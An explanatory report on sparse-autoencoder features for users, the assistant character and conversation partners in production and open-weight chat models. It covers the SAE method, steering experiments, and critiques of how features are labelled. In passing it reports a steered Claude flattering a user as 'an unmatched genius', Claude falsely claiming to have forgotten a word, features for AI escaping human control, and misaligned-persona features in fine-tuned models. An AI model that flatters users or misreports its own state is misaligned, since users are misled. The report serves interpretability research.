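# Dictionary-learning features about users, assistants and conversation partners in production language models

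## What a feature is, and what would count as a subsystem

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers use dictionary learning to break the network's internal activity into a long list of separate parts called features, many of which match something a person can describe, such as a city, a programming error or a tone of voice. Companies turn language models into chat products by training them further on conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has applied dictionary learning to production models, meaning models that it serves to the public. Some of the features concern the conversation itself, including the person typing, the assistant character that answers, flattery, the feelings of either party, and the fact that one party is a human and the other an AI.

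How these features relate to one another is less clear. They may form a separate unit inside the network, specialised for talking with people. They may equally be ordinary features that are active when the network processes a novel or a forum thread and are also useful in a chat. Deciding between these possibilities requires exact definitions, starting with what a conversation is to the network.

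### A conversation as one sequence of tokens

The network receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words, rather than as the separate turns shown in a chat window. Software first joins the messages into a single string, with a label before each one to mark the speaker, and then cuts the string into tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a software library for running language models, states, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens".

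Formats differ from model to model. Anthropic's starts the user's message with "Human:" and the reply with "Assistant:". Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* covers the Gemma models up to Gemma 3, which are open-weight (anyone can download their parameters). It specifies one marker to open a turn, another to close it, and only two roles, user and model, so developers have to put standing instructions inside the user's first message. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* replaces the markers and adds a system role for such instructions. Even two chat models built on the same base network can use different formats. Hugging Face compares two such models, one of which marks the start and end of the user's messages but doesn't label the reply, while the other labels both speakers.

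The turn boundary is the formatting between one message and the next. At the last token before the reply, the network must already have the information required to begin that reply. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) took many of their measurements at this token, the colon after "Assistant", in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The network also computes a prediction at every other position, including the middle of the user's message, where the chat software doesn't use it. For example, if the software leaves out the label that opens the reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, as Hugging Face warns. This happens because the network learns to continue books, news, code and forum threads before any chat training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing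 a forum thread well requires some model of each participant's goals, style and temperament. Chat training then adjusts the parameters to improve the replies in one role.

Marks and colleagues call the character in that role the Assistant and distinguish it from the network that produces its words, as one would distinguish a character from its author. The user is another speaker whose text the same network can continue. The conversation partner is whoever the current speaker is addressing, so it is the user while the Assistant speaks and the Assistant while the user speaks. A feature for "the other party is upset" could therefore be about either of them, depending on whose turn it is.

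### From activations to features

At each token position, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, a list of often thousands of numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. By the middle layers, the vector carries information about its token, the text before it and what is likely to follow. Any information the network holds about the user at that point is also in this vector.

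Looking at the numbers individually helps little, because each one usually helps represent many unrelated things. Most work in this area starts from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern across all the numbers, and that the concept's strength is how far the vector extends in that direction. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*.

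Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained one to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra ones along directions that were no longer perpendicular. This is called superposition. Features stored this way can interfere, because activity along one direction looks like faint activity along its neighbours, but interference is rare when the features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of the toy result carries over to real networks.

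A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network for undoing the packing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. They first rescaled the residual-stream vectors to a standard average size. The SAE's first half, the encoder, turns a vector *x* into one number per feature:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

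Here eᵢ is a list of weights learned for feature *i*, aᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The feature is off unless *x* extends far enough along eᵢ. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a learned vector whose direction is that of feature *i*, and *b* is a learned vector that stays the same for every input. The number of features is far larger than the number of dimensions. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small, averaged over many tokens of text:

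L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity at a rate set by λ and so pushes most features to zero on most tokens. The penalty also multiplies each fᵢ by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its decoder vector. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate, which would not make the features any sparser. The loss uses no concept labels, so training learns whichever features help rebuild the activations while keeping the penalty low.

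As a made-up example, suppose a token's vector is (2.9, 1.9, 2.2, 0.9), λ is 0.05, and the encoder activates three features from a large dictionary, each with a direction of length one.

| Part | Activation | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for help | 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Cooking | 3 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.8, 2.4, 0) |
| Politeness | 1 | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) |
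| Fixed vector *b* | | | (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1) |
| Rebuilt vector | | | (2.8, 1.9, 2.4, 0.9) |

The rebuilt vector is off by 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, for a squared error of 0.05. The penalty is 0.05 times the total activity of 6, or 0.30, so the loss is 0.35. Switching off the politeness feature would lower the penalty by 0.05 but raise the error to 1.17, so the loss is lower with the feature on. A feature that reduced the error by less than it added to the penalty would stay off.

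The features found depend on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that a single San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the next size up and eleven in the largest, an effect known as feature splitting. A count of "user features" therefore partly reflects the dictionary size the researchers chose. Information can also be present without a feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. The same caution applies to crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained jointly on several layers or several models.

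### Names, interventions and probes

An SAE produces directions and activations, which researchers then have to label. They usually start by collecting the passages that activate a feature most strongly and looking for what they share. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top twenty. Since no one can read the examples for millions of features, a language model often writes the description. One way to check the description is to have the labelling model predict, from the description alone, how active the feature will be on unseen text. Another is to have a model use a rubric to rate how well activating passages fit the description. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features this way.

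These ratings measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, is much harder to measure, and Templeton and colleagues report having trouble measuring it. Features about dialogue can also be mislabeled if people read only the passages that activate them most strongly. For example, a feature's top twenty passages might all show users thanking a chatbot, while the feature is also active, a little less strongly, whenever a character in a novel thanks a shopkeeper. The label "user gratitude" would fit every passage that anyone had looked at, but it would be wrong because the feature isn't specific to users.

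The remedy is to test the feature on inputs similar to those that activate it. Templeton and colleagues tested a feature that was active on a misspelt variable in a Python program. It was also active on similar bugs in two other programming languages but inactive on spelling mistakes in English prose, so the label "typo" was too broad. "Typo in code" was too narrow, because the feature was also active on division by zero.

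Researchers label a feature by what accompanies it. To learn what the feature does, they steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations, or removing it, during a run, and compare the output with that of an unedited run. Clamping is a form of steering that holds one feature at a chosen value. In the worked example, clamping politeness at 5 instead of 1 adds four units of its direction, a total of (2.4, 0, 0, 3.2), and every later layer computes from the altered vector. Templeton and colleagues give the steering strength as a multiple of the highest activation they had recorded for the feature. At ten times that maximum, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge led Claude 3 Sonnet to describe itself as the bridge. Sofroniew and colleagues give the strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual-stream vector.

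The strength of steering affects what one can conclude. Steering a feature at ten times its natural maximum shows that its direction can produce a behaviour, but not that it normally does. Removing a feature that is already active comes closer to showing its normal role, though other features may compensate for the loss.

Some directions in this literature are probes rather than features. To build a probe, a researcher chooses a concept and starts from texts labelled for it. For each of 171 emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, with a character experiencing that emotion. They averaged the residual stream over each emotion's stories, starting at the fiftieth token, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed the main patterns of variation that also appeared in emotionally neutral transcripts,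 since those probably reflected something other than emotion.

This procedure produces a direction for every word on the list, whether or not the network represents that emotion separately. An SAE might learn one feature for several of the words, several features for one word, or none. Probes are therefore suited to testing whether the network carries some information about a speaker. A learned dictionary is a better, though imperfect, guide to how the network divides up that information.

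### Five tests

Here, a subsystem is a set of features more closely tied to one another than to the rest of the dictionary. Features can be tied in five ways, each of which can be tested.

Features can lie close together, and the standard measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. In the worked example, "request for help" and "politeness" have a similarity of 0.6, while "cooking" has 0 with both. Closeness alone is weak evidence of a subsystem. Templeton and colleagues found that neighbouring features tend to have related meanings whatever the subject, so features for flattery, praise and compliments should sit together even in a network that had never processed a chat. Comparing features across topics is more informative. If "the user is upset" lies nearer to "the Assistant apologises" than to "a character in a story is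 upset", the features are arranged by their role in the dialogue. The opposite result would mean that they are arranged by emotion.

Two features can be active together far more often than chance because both are active at the same kind of token position. Suppose each conversation has 100 tokens and one turn boundary, and two features are active only at that boundary, each in an independently chosen random half of the conversations. Each is active on 0.5% of all tokens. If they were independent across all tokens, they would be active together on 0.0025% of them, but they are active together on 0.25%, a hundred times as many. At the boundary, they are active together a quarter of the time, as expected if they are independent there, so the whole association comes from their shared position. Co-activation therefore counts towards a subsystem only if it remains above chance when measured within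 the same kind of position, and preferably among conversations on the same subject.

These features can respond specifically to the roles of human and AI, rather than to any two speakers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for testing this in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, a study of open-weight models. They put the same text into an Assistant message, a User message and a System message, changing only the speaker label, and measured how far the network's representation of the text moved. Because any change of context moves the representation somewhat, they compared these shifts with the shift caused by keeping the text in a User message and changing one ordinary word in the sentence before it.

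For features about dialogue, the design also needs a condition in which two people have the same exchange in a story or an interview. A feature that separates Assistant from User may only be separating the speaker who answers from the speaker who asks. If so, it should also separate a librarian answering a question from the visitor who asked it.

Features in a subsystem can influence one another. Two features may also activate together without being connected, because both depend on a third thing. For example, the word "funeral" could activate both a feature for the user's grief and a feature for a gentle tone. In a subsystem, the grief feature would itself raise the gentle-tone feature. Within a single pass through the network, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so a dictionary for a single layer cannot show it. Researchers instead use attribution graphs, which map which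 features raised or lowered which others on one prompt. The relevant measure is the share of the influence on these features that comes from other members of the set.

Finally, intervening on one feature in a subsystem can change the others' behaviour in a related way. For example, if a researcher clamps a feature for the user's distress at a high value, features for the Assistant's concern should rise and the reply should soften. A reply that merely becomes garbled is not evidence of a subsystem, since a large enough push in any direction disturbs the whole network. To control for this, researchers can compare the result with a push of the same size in a random direction, as Li and colleagues did for their edits, and with an equally strong push on a feature unrelated to the dialogue, such as one for cooking.

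The role test is the only one the others cannot replace. A network might contain a set of features for conversation in general, equally active for a user and an assistant, a doctor and a patient, or two detectives in a novel. Those features could lie close together, be active together, feed into one another and respond jointly to an intervention. They would then form a coherent but general-purpose unit.

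### Three candidate answers

Marks and colleagues contrast two possibilities. The Assistant could have been "learned from scratch" during chat training, with internal representations unrelated to those of any other character. Or the network could reuse the representations it already had for describing people and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether the network represents emotions differently, "perhaps in a privileged way", when they belong to the Assistant.

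The first answer is that the features about users, assistants and conversation partners form a dedicated subsystem. The second is that they are scattered general-purpose features. On this view, the same flattery feature is active on a courtier in a play and in a chat, where it is used together with features for the topic, language and layout of the reply. The third answer is a compromise, in which a small dedicated core represents who is speaking and in what role, and general features represent everything else.

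| Test | Dedicated subsystem | Scattered general-purpose features | Small core that draws on general features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Near one another, far from their counterparts in fiction | Near their counterparts in fiction | A few near one another, the rest beside their topic |
| Co-activation | High even at the same token position | No more than position and subject explain | High in the core, otherwise as the subject requires |
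| Roles | Active for a human and an AI, weak or absent for other pairs | The same for any two speakers | Only the core follows the roles |
| Causal influence | Mostly within the set | Mostly to and from features outside it | From the core out to general features |
| Intervention | Clamping one shifts the others and the reply together | Clamping one changes the reply in that respect only | Clamping a core feature shifts many general ones, but hardly the reverse |

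Almost any mixture of results can seem to support the compromise, so it needs a stricter definition to be worth testing. The same few features should pass all five tests, and they should influence the general features far more than the general features influence them. If one group of features lies close together, a different group follows the roles, and a third responds to interventions, there is no core, and the scattered answer fits better.

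The available tools may also make general-purpose features easier to find than dedicated ones. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which features that the network reuses from its earlier training may be easier to interpret than those it acquired during chat training, so researchers disproportionately name the reused ones. The text used to train a dictionary may add to this bias. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept gets its own feature depends closely on how often it occurs in the training data, and they trained their SAEs on a mixture much like the one used in Claude's pre-training, where conversations with an AI assistant are presumably a small share. Failing to find a dedicated feature is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and finding one despite this bias deserves more weight.

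## Inspecting a production model's dictionary

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published the first catalogue of conversational features in a production model, the chat-trained version of Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked for features that were active on prompts of interest, read the passages that activated each one most strongly, and clamped a few of the features. This kind of inspection can show whether a feature is also active outside chats, which is the information the role test requires.

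### Three dictionaries trained without chats

The study's three middle-layer SAEs have 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. Each feature's identifier starts with the approximate size of its dictionary, so 1M/80091 is feature number 80,091 in the smallest one. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructed vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that none of ten million sample tokens activated them. The largest dictionary therefore had roughly 12 million features in use.

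Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Features about users could also be missing, and the choice of training text made that more likely because it contained no conversations in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format. The researchers drew the passages they display for each feature from the Pile and Common Crawl, public datasets that also lacked such conversations. Even if an SAE had learned a feature specific to chats with Claude, those passages might not have shown what it was for.

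Templeton and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they would like to include chat data in future. They also find it encouraging that the features work on inputs so different from the SAEs' training text. For example, some features activate on images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

### Features for dialogue and praise

Several features were active across a wide variety of prompts in the chat format. The table lists three of these, followed by three that Templeton and colleagues group under sycophancy. The names come from the passages of ordinary text that activate each feature most strongly.

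| Feature | Name | What its top passages include |
|---|---|---|
| 1M/80091 | Dialogue speakers and assistants | The end of an interview; lines labelled "Host", "Secretary" and "NPC" (a character in a game); a narrator's mention of an assistant |
| 1M/761524 | Chat bots | People questioning Alexa, Google and a bot called Olivia |
| 1M/546766 | Dialogue | A retold conversation with lines labelled "Me" and "Him"; a job candidate's long silence; film dialogue |
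| 1M/847723 | Sycophantic praise | A toast to the Emperor Nero; someone addressing "your Czarness" |
| 34M/19922975 | Empathy, or "yeah, me too" | Film characters who reply that they are orphans too, or have braces too |
| 34M/19415708 | Sarcastic praise | Forum users mocking one another's intelligence |

Almost all of this text is film dialogue, interviews and forum posts. The feature closest to a dedicated core for the assistant character is 1M/80091, which appears to activate especially reliably on chat prompts. Templeton and colleagues speculate that it is important for representing Claude's assistant character. However, its top passages include an interview between two people, so it isn't specific to conversations between a human and an AI. The passages also mix speaker labels with the word "assistant" in a narrator's sentence. A Claude prompt combines the two, because the label before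 the reply is "Assistant". Running the same prompts with the label changed to "Librarian" would help separate their effects, but the study doesn't report such a test.

The chat bots feature does better on the role test because most of its displayed passages show a person talking to a machine. It also shows that a feature can track the roles of human and AI without coming from Claude's own conversations, since films and forums already contain people talking to Alexa.

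The praise features differ by the kind of praise. One covers flattery of the powerful, another covers sarcasm, and a third, 34M/31749434, covers exaggerated descriptions of things, especially products in advertisements. None of the names distinguishes a user from any other person who receives praise. This fits the view that flattery is a general-purpose feature, but the top passages came from text without chats, so they could hardly have shown a feature specific to users.

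### What clamping changed

To clamp a feature, Templeton and colleagues split each residual-stream vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error. They changed the feature's value in the reconstruction and added the error back unchanged. They did this at every token position, so the clamp applied both while the network processed the user's message and while it produced the reply. An effect on the reply could therefore come from a changed representation of the user or from a changed way of answering, and these experiments can't separate the two.

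In the flattery experiment, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, Claude answered that the saying was an old idiom, traceable to at least the 1800s. With the sycophantic praise feature set to five times its maximum, Claude called the saying brilliant and the user "an unmatched genius". The feature's top passages show people flattering emperors, and it was found without chat data, yet it changed how Claude treated a user. This is good evidence that the network can use a general feature in a conversation with a user. Because the feature was set so far above its normal range, the experiment doesn't show that it causes the flattery users ordinarily see. Later steering experiments on flattery, covered in their own section below, are more systematic.

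The researchers also built steering directions for seven concepts without the dictionary, by subtracting the average activations on a few negative examples from the average on a few positive ones. For "agreement", this direction steered the model about as well as the feature did. For flattery and four other concepts, only the feature worked. The researchers add that more examples may close the gap.

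Templeton and colleagues clamped the assistant feature, 1M/80091, to minus two times its maximum value and asked the model who it was. The unsteered model described itself as an AI created by Anthropic, while the steered model answered, "I am a person who is here to help you." They take this as a sign that the feature supports the assistant character.

That reading is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The clamp set the feature to a negative value, which an SAE's encoder never produces. This did not just remove the feature but pushed the vector in the opposite direction, which may never happen in normal use. Clamping the feature at zero would be a better test of its usual role. Also, if this were a single core feature for the whole character, clamping it should have removed both the claim to be an AI and the offer of help. Only the claim disappeared, which suggests that the network represents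 being an AI and being helpful at least partly separately.

Templeton and colleagues also report that interesting results typically required setting a feature to values outside its natural range, though extreme values, such as a hundred times the maximum, usually produced nonsense. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while in normal use several related features would be active together. If so, a feature for the Assistant normally works as part of a group, but it is unclear whether that group is specific to dialogue.

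Two other experiments show ordinary features influencing the model's answers in more natural conditions. In one, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. It claimed to have done so, although a network of this kind can't delete part of its own input. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflict was active. The passages that activate this feature most strongly include one about a character in "a terrible quandary" and one by a forum user torn over an arbitration clause. When the researchers clamped the feature at twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. So some of the features involved in being candid with a user are also active on fiction and forum posts.

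In the other experiment, which involved no chat, the prompt stated that John says he wants to be alone, and the model had to complete a sentence about how he feels. The researchers clamped each active feature to zero in turn and measured how far this shifted the model's prediction from "sad" toward "happy". The two largest effects came from a feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness. Clamping to zero gives better evidence of the features' normal role than clamping at five times the maximum. The result shows that the network uses general features to infer a speaker's emotion. The experiment didn't test whether the same two features would represent a sad user.

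### Questions to the model about itself

Templeton and colleagues also asked Claude what it was like to be it, what was going on in its head, how it was doing and how it felt. From the features most active on these questions, they filtered out those that were also active on a question about the day's weather. Their table lists twelve of the features that remained:

- Four concern machines: robots and cyborgs, machines called "he" or "she", AI that escapes human control, and statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions.
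- Three concern stranger predicaments, namely ghosts and souls, being trapped, and fictional characters who realise that they are fictional.
- Two concern everyday exchanges: people who answer "I'm fine" without meaning it, and employees doing service work.
- The last three concern wording, namely first-person pronouns, quotation marks and negation.

The researchers conclude that the model's representation of its assistant character draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised. They warn that active features for dangerous AI or consciousness don't imply that the model has malicious goals or is conscious. The model might use features for emotion to generate a statement that it has no emotions, or a feature for harmful AI to generate an explanation that its training aims to make it harmless.

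The weather question also limits what we can learn about a subsystem from the list. Because it uses the same chat format, the filter removes any feature that is active in every chat, including those of a permanently active core. The filter also keeps features for anyone's feelings, because the weather question doesn't involve feelings. This is probably why the feature for an insincere "I'm fine" stayed on the list. Running the model on a written interview in which a nurse is asked the same four questions would show which of the twelve features are specific to the Assistant.

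The features are also ranked by activation, which can be a poor guide to their effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues compared each feature's activation with the effect of clamping the feature to zero, on the sentence about John and on a geography prompt, and found a correlation of only 0.12. The correlation was 0.81 for attribution, an estimate that combines the feature's activation with how the output depends on the feature's direction. The features most active when someone asks Claude how it feels may therefore contribute little to the answer.

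An appendix lists six more features from the largest dictionary under the heading "Representations of Self". They cover ghosts, objects with desires, objects without awareness, code for prompting language models, the limitations of ChatGPT, and AI systems that can answer follow-up questions and reject improper requests. All six could plausibly have come from text about AI or from fiction, and none of their names refers to the user.

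### Whether the names can be trusted

The online critique *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features from their top passages. Its example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whose name it compares to calling water "the drowning liquid". According to the critique, the name fits only at very high activations, which its author estimates by eye at under 10% of the total, and text at the median activation has nothing to do with the bridge.

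The estimate comes from a plot of the study's specificity scores, which run from 0 (the text is irrelevant to the feature's description) to 3 (the description fits the text cleanly). Templeton and colleagues report that strong activations matched the description well for all four features they tested, and that specificity fell as the activations weakened. They suggest that weak activations might indicate low confidence that the concept is present, or related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks. They also list imperfect training, interference between features and a slightly wrong description as possible causes.

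They add that weak activations matter less, because the strongest have the most impact on the model's behaviour. A reader who replied to the critique similarly suggests weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, with a strength of 1 on 900 of them and 20 on the other 100, and its name fits only the strong group. The name then fits 10% of the tokens but about 69% of the total activation (2,000 out of 2,900).

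Weighting is a fair reply when the aim is to explain large effects on the output, but it doesn't help much with detection. According to the critique, an alarm based on the code error feature would sound for many things that aren't errors, and raising its threshold would make it miss some errors. An alarm for flattery could fail in the same way. The reader who suggested weighting also concedes that weak activations have some effect on later computation, so an explanation that ignores them is incomplete.

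The objection is stronger for features about conversation. The four features that Claude 3 Opus scored in detail concern a bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport, and the researchers chose them because they were easy to interpret. The six features in the table above have no published scores of this kind. The study also does not report how strongly chats activate 1M/80091 compared with its maximum, which comes from text without chats. If a typical chat activates it at a tenth of that maximum, its name may not describe what it represents in chats.

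Sensitivity is even less certain. Templeton and colleagues explain that it is hard to generate unbiased test text about a concept, and that a feature may represent something narrower than its name. As a basic check, they tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's Golden Gate Bridge article in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active feature on each. They report no similar check for flattery, so Claude might flatter a user without activating the sycophantic praise feature.

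It is also unclear whether another dictionary would contain the same features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* counts 22 safety-related features listed for the smallest dictionary, only 7 of which have related features listed for the largest. The count probably understates the overlap, because the published lists include only some of each dictionary's features. One reader was 80% confident that a search of the full largest dictionary would find at least some of the missing ones. Feature splitting, which a later section covers, also makes features harder to match. Each of the six features in the table comes from a single dictionary, and the study lists no counterparts in the other two.

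### Public dictionaries of open-weight chat models

Outsiders can't examine Claude's activations, but they can train and share dictionaries for open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website that gives each feature its own page, hosts a dictionary of 131,072 features for layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba. At least two of the dictionary's features have labels that refer to speakers' turns.

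Feature 124734, which is active on about one token in 1,100, has three labels on Neuronpedia. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the automatic one, "Web content and questions". A visitor to the site had OpenAI's GPT-5 write the other two, which refer to a user's question turns and to the markers between messages, especially just after a user's message. Feature 62992, which is active on about one token in 670, has only one label, which the same visitor requested. It refers to the markers that open the Assistant's reply.

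These labels are hard to verify. Neither page shows any passages that activate the feature. Both list the next tokens that the feature's direction most directly promotes, but the weights are tiny, and the tokens include "berries" and "tearing" for one feature and "aging" and "omit" for the other. Because of its automatic label, anyone searching for "user" or "turn" would also have missed 124734's connection with dialogue. In the same release, the only label Neuronpedia gives one layer 7 feature is a closing bracket.

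According to Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* page, the researcher Andy Arditi released the dictionary in September 2025. The accompanying post, *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, studies models that start to misbehave in general after training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. It compares a model's average activations before and after that training and identifies the features that best account for the difference, including features for villains and gaslighting. The turn-boundary features are a by-product of this work, and nobody chose them to show how a network represents its users.

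A label for a turn-boundary feature may be correct but leave out the information that the feature carries about the context. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 report from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes this problem in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. Many of the most influential features are active on formatting tokens, punctuation and other pivotal points in a reply. Claude, which wrote the labels, tended to describe only the tokens themselves. For example, a feature labelled "start of the Assistant's reply" could be active only when the reply ought to be formal. Goodfire had given Claude examples from the whole range of activation strengths, so this failure is separate from the one that the critique of Anthropic's study describes.

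Goodfire also found that training an SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, produced the most useful features for chat. Training on ordinary web text also produced interesting features, but they worked less well in chats. Goodfire conjectures that features that set a reply's style often occur on special formatting tokens that web text lacks. If the same holds for Claude, the 2024 dictionaries would have been worst at finding the features that a dedicated subsystem would need.

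Goodfire found "echo" features in Llama's dictionary, which were active on similar inputs. Strengthening a behaviour usually took one feature, while suppressing it often required pushing down several. In the assistant experiment, a single negative clamp was enough to change Claude's account of itself, but Goodfire's results suggest that other features for the assistant character may have remained active. Goodfire's report lists no features for users, and the public can no longer search its catalogue through the demonstration or programming interface, which the company withdrew in February 2026.

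Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025, is a much larger collection. It covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025, *Gemma Scope 2*) made the chat dictionaries by taking SAEs already trained on the base models and training them further on real users' prompts and the Gemma models' replies. This supplies the chat data missing from Anthropic's study. But because each chat dictionary starts as a base-model dictionary, a strong resemblance between the two is partly a product of the method.

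Their training also penalized features that were active too often, and it eliminated all features active on more than 10% of tokens. A feature that stayed on throughout the Assistant's replies would be active on half or more of the tokens in many chats. If the same penalty applied during the chat training, the SAE would have had to split such a feature or leave it out. A search for an always-on role feature could then fail because of how the researchers trained the dictionary.

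To test the labels, McDougall and colleagues had a language model describe a feature and then use the description to pick out the passages that activate it. Features that were active less often tended to score better. The scores they present are for a base model with one billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the quality of labels for user or role features in the chat models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* identifies its example features from the largest chat model only by layer and number. The next section covers a study of speakers in Gemma 3 that tests roles directly instead of relying on labels.

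He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, added dictionaries for three Qwen3 chat models with up to eight billion parameters. They demonstrate the dictionaries by showing that selected features can push the models towards refusing requests.

### Production models since 2024

In June 2024, weeks after Anthropic's study, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, which OpenAI was serving to the public, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained it on 40 billion tokens and directly set how many features could be active at once, instead of relying on a penalty to limit the number. They mainly studied how a dictionary's quality changes with its size and sparsity. They also released code, a tool for viewing features, and dictionaries for open models.

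Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) later used SAEs on GPT-4o, another production model. They found that a small number of features for undesirable personas, such as toxic and sarcastic ones, caused the general misbehaviour that Arditi later studied in smaller models. Those features describe the character who is speaking. Dictionary features for the person being addressed are harder to find in this published work, and Sofroniew and colleagues used probes to look for the other speaker's emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has continued to use dictionaries on newer Claude models to trace causes on individual prompts and to audit models before release.

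## Comparing the Assistant, assigned roles and story characters

In the role test, researchers have the same network speak as several characters to see which features follow the Assistant and which appear for any speaker. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google chat model with four billion parameters, and repeats the main steps on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It concludes that roles assigned by the user keep a core of Assistant features that story characters lack. If this conclusion is right, it is some of the best evidence so far for the third candidate answer, a small dedicated core.

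### Three settings and four rounds of filtering

The study uses 42,500 samples in three settings. In the Assistant setting, the model answers emotional messages as itself. Danilov and colleagues made 7,500 samples for this setting by rewriting each of 100 neutral everyday messages in 75 ways, combining 25 emotions with three targets (the model, the user and a third party). In the Roleplay setting, which has 30,000 samples, the messages follow an instruction such as "You are a dog named Poppy." The other roles are a CD shop janitor named Jamy, an English teacher named Jane and a factory robot. The remaining 5,000 samples ask for a story in which a character expresses one of the emotions. The model wrote 50 tokens in reply to each sample.

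The researchers used the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, with about 65,000 features each, at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34. They recorded which features were active at the turn boundary, the five tokens that end with the newline just before the reply. They did the same at "you" in the user's message and "I" in the reply, which both refer to whoever is answering. They didn't examine "I" in the user's message, so their findings cover the Assistant as a speaker and as the user's conversation partner, but reveal little about how the network represents the user.

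They then kept only features active in at least 40% of samples at a boundary position, or 60% at a pronoun. The paper describes this as a share of the whole dataset, but one of the features they kept is active only in stories, which make up 12% of the samples, so they presumably applied the threshold within each setting. They also discarded features that were about equally active everywhere. Finally, they tested the boundary features by rewording the instructions, for example from "You are" to "Respond as", and dropped any that were no longer active.

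In the last round, the researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting twice each feature's peak activation at every token. They used 12 new prompts that asked about the model's identity, assigned it a role or requested a story. Three outputs per prompt in each direction gave 72 outputs per feature. A second language model, Qwen 3.7 Max, compared these with unsteered outputs and looked for one coherent effect. The researchers kept a feature if the effect appeared in at least 10 of the 12 outputs for each of at least two of the six combinations of prompt type and direction. They then labelled the remaining features by hand.

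The judge agreed with a human annotator on about 92% of 191 checked outputs. This shows that the judge could recognise an effect, but not that the effect was specific to the feature. Random directions often passed the same steering filter: 36 of 50 at layer 9, 30 at layer 17 and 20 at layer 22. Most had muddled effects, and none brought out the Assistant.

Before filtering, 11,755, 31,357 and 26,364 features were active at these positions in the three layers. Filtering left 108, 225 and 196, less than 1% in each case.

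### What the settings have in common

Danilov and colleagues count a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there is at least half of its highest average in any setting. By this measure, the Assistant shares 30, 44 and 24 features with the roles at the three layers, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. Most of the features shared with the stories concern content, tone, text structure or emotion. In Llama, with separately trained SAEs, the Assistant shares 45, 27 and 34 features with the roles and 0, 2 and 4 with the stories.

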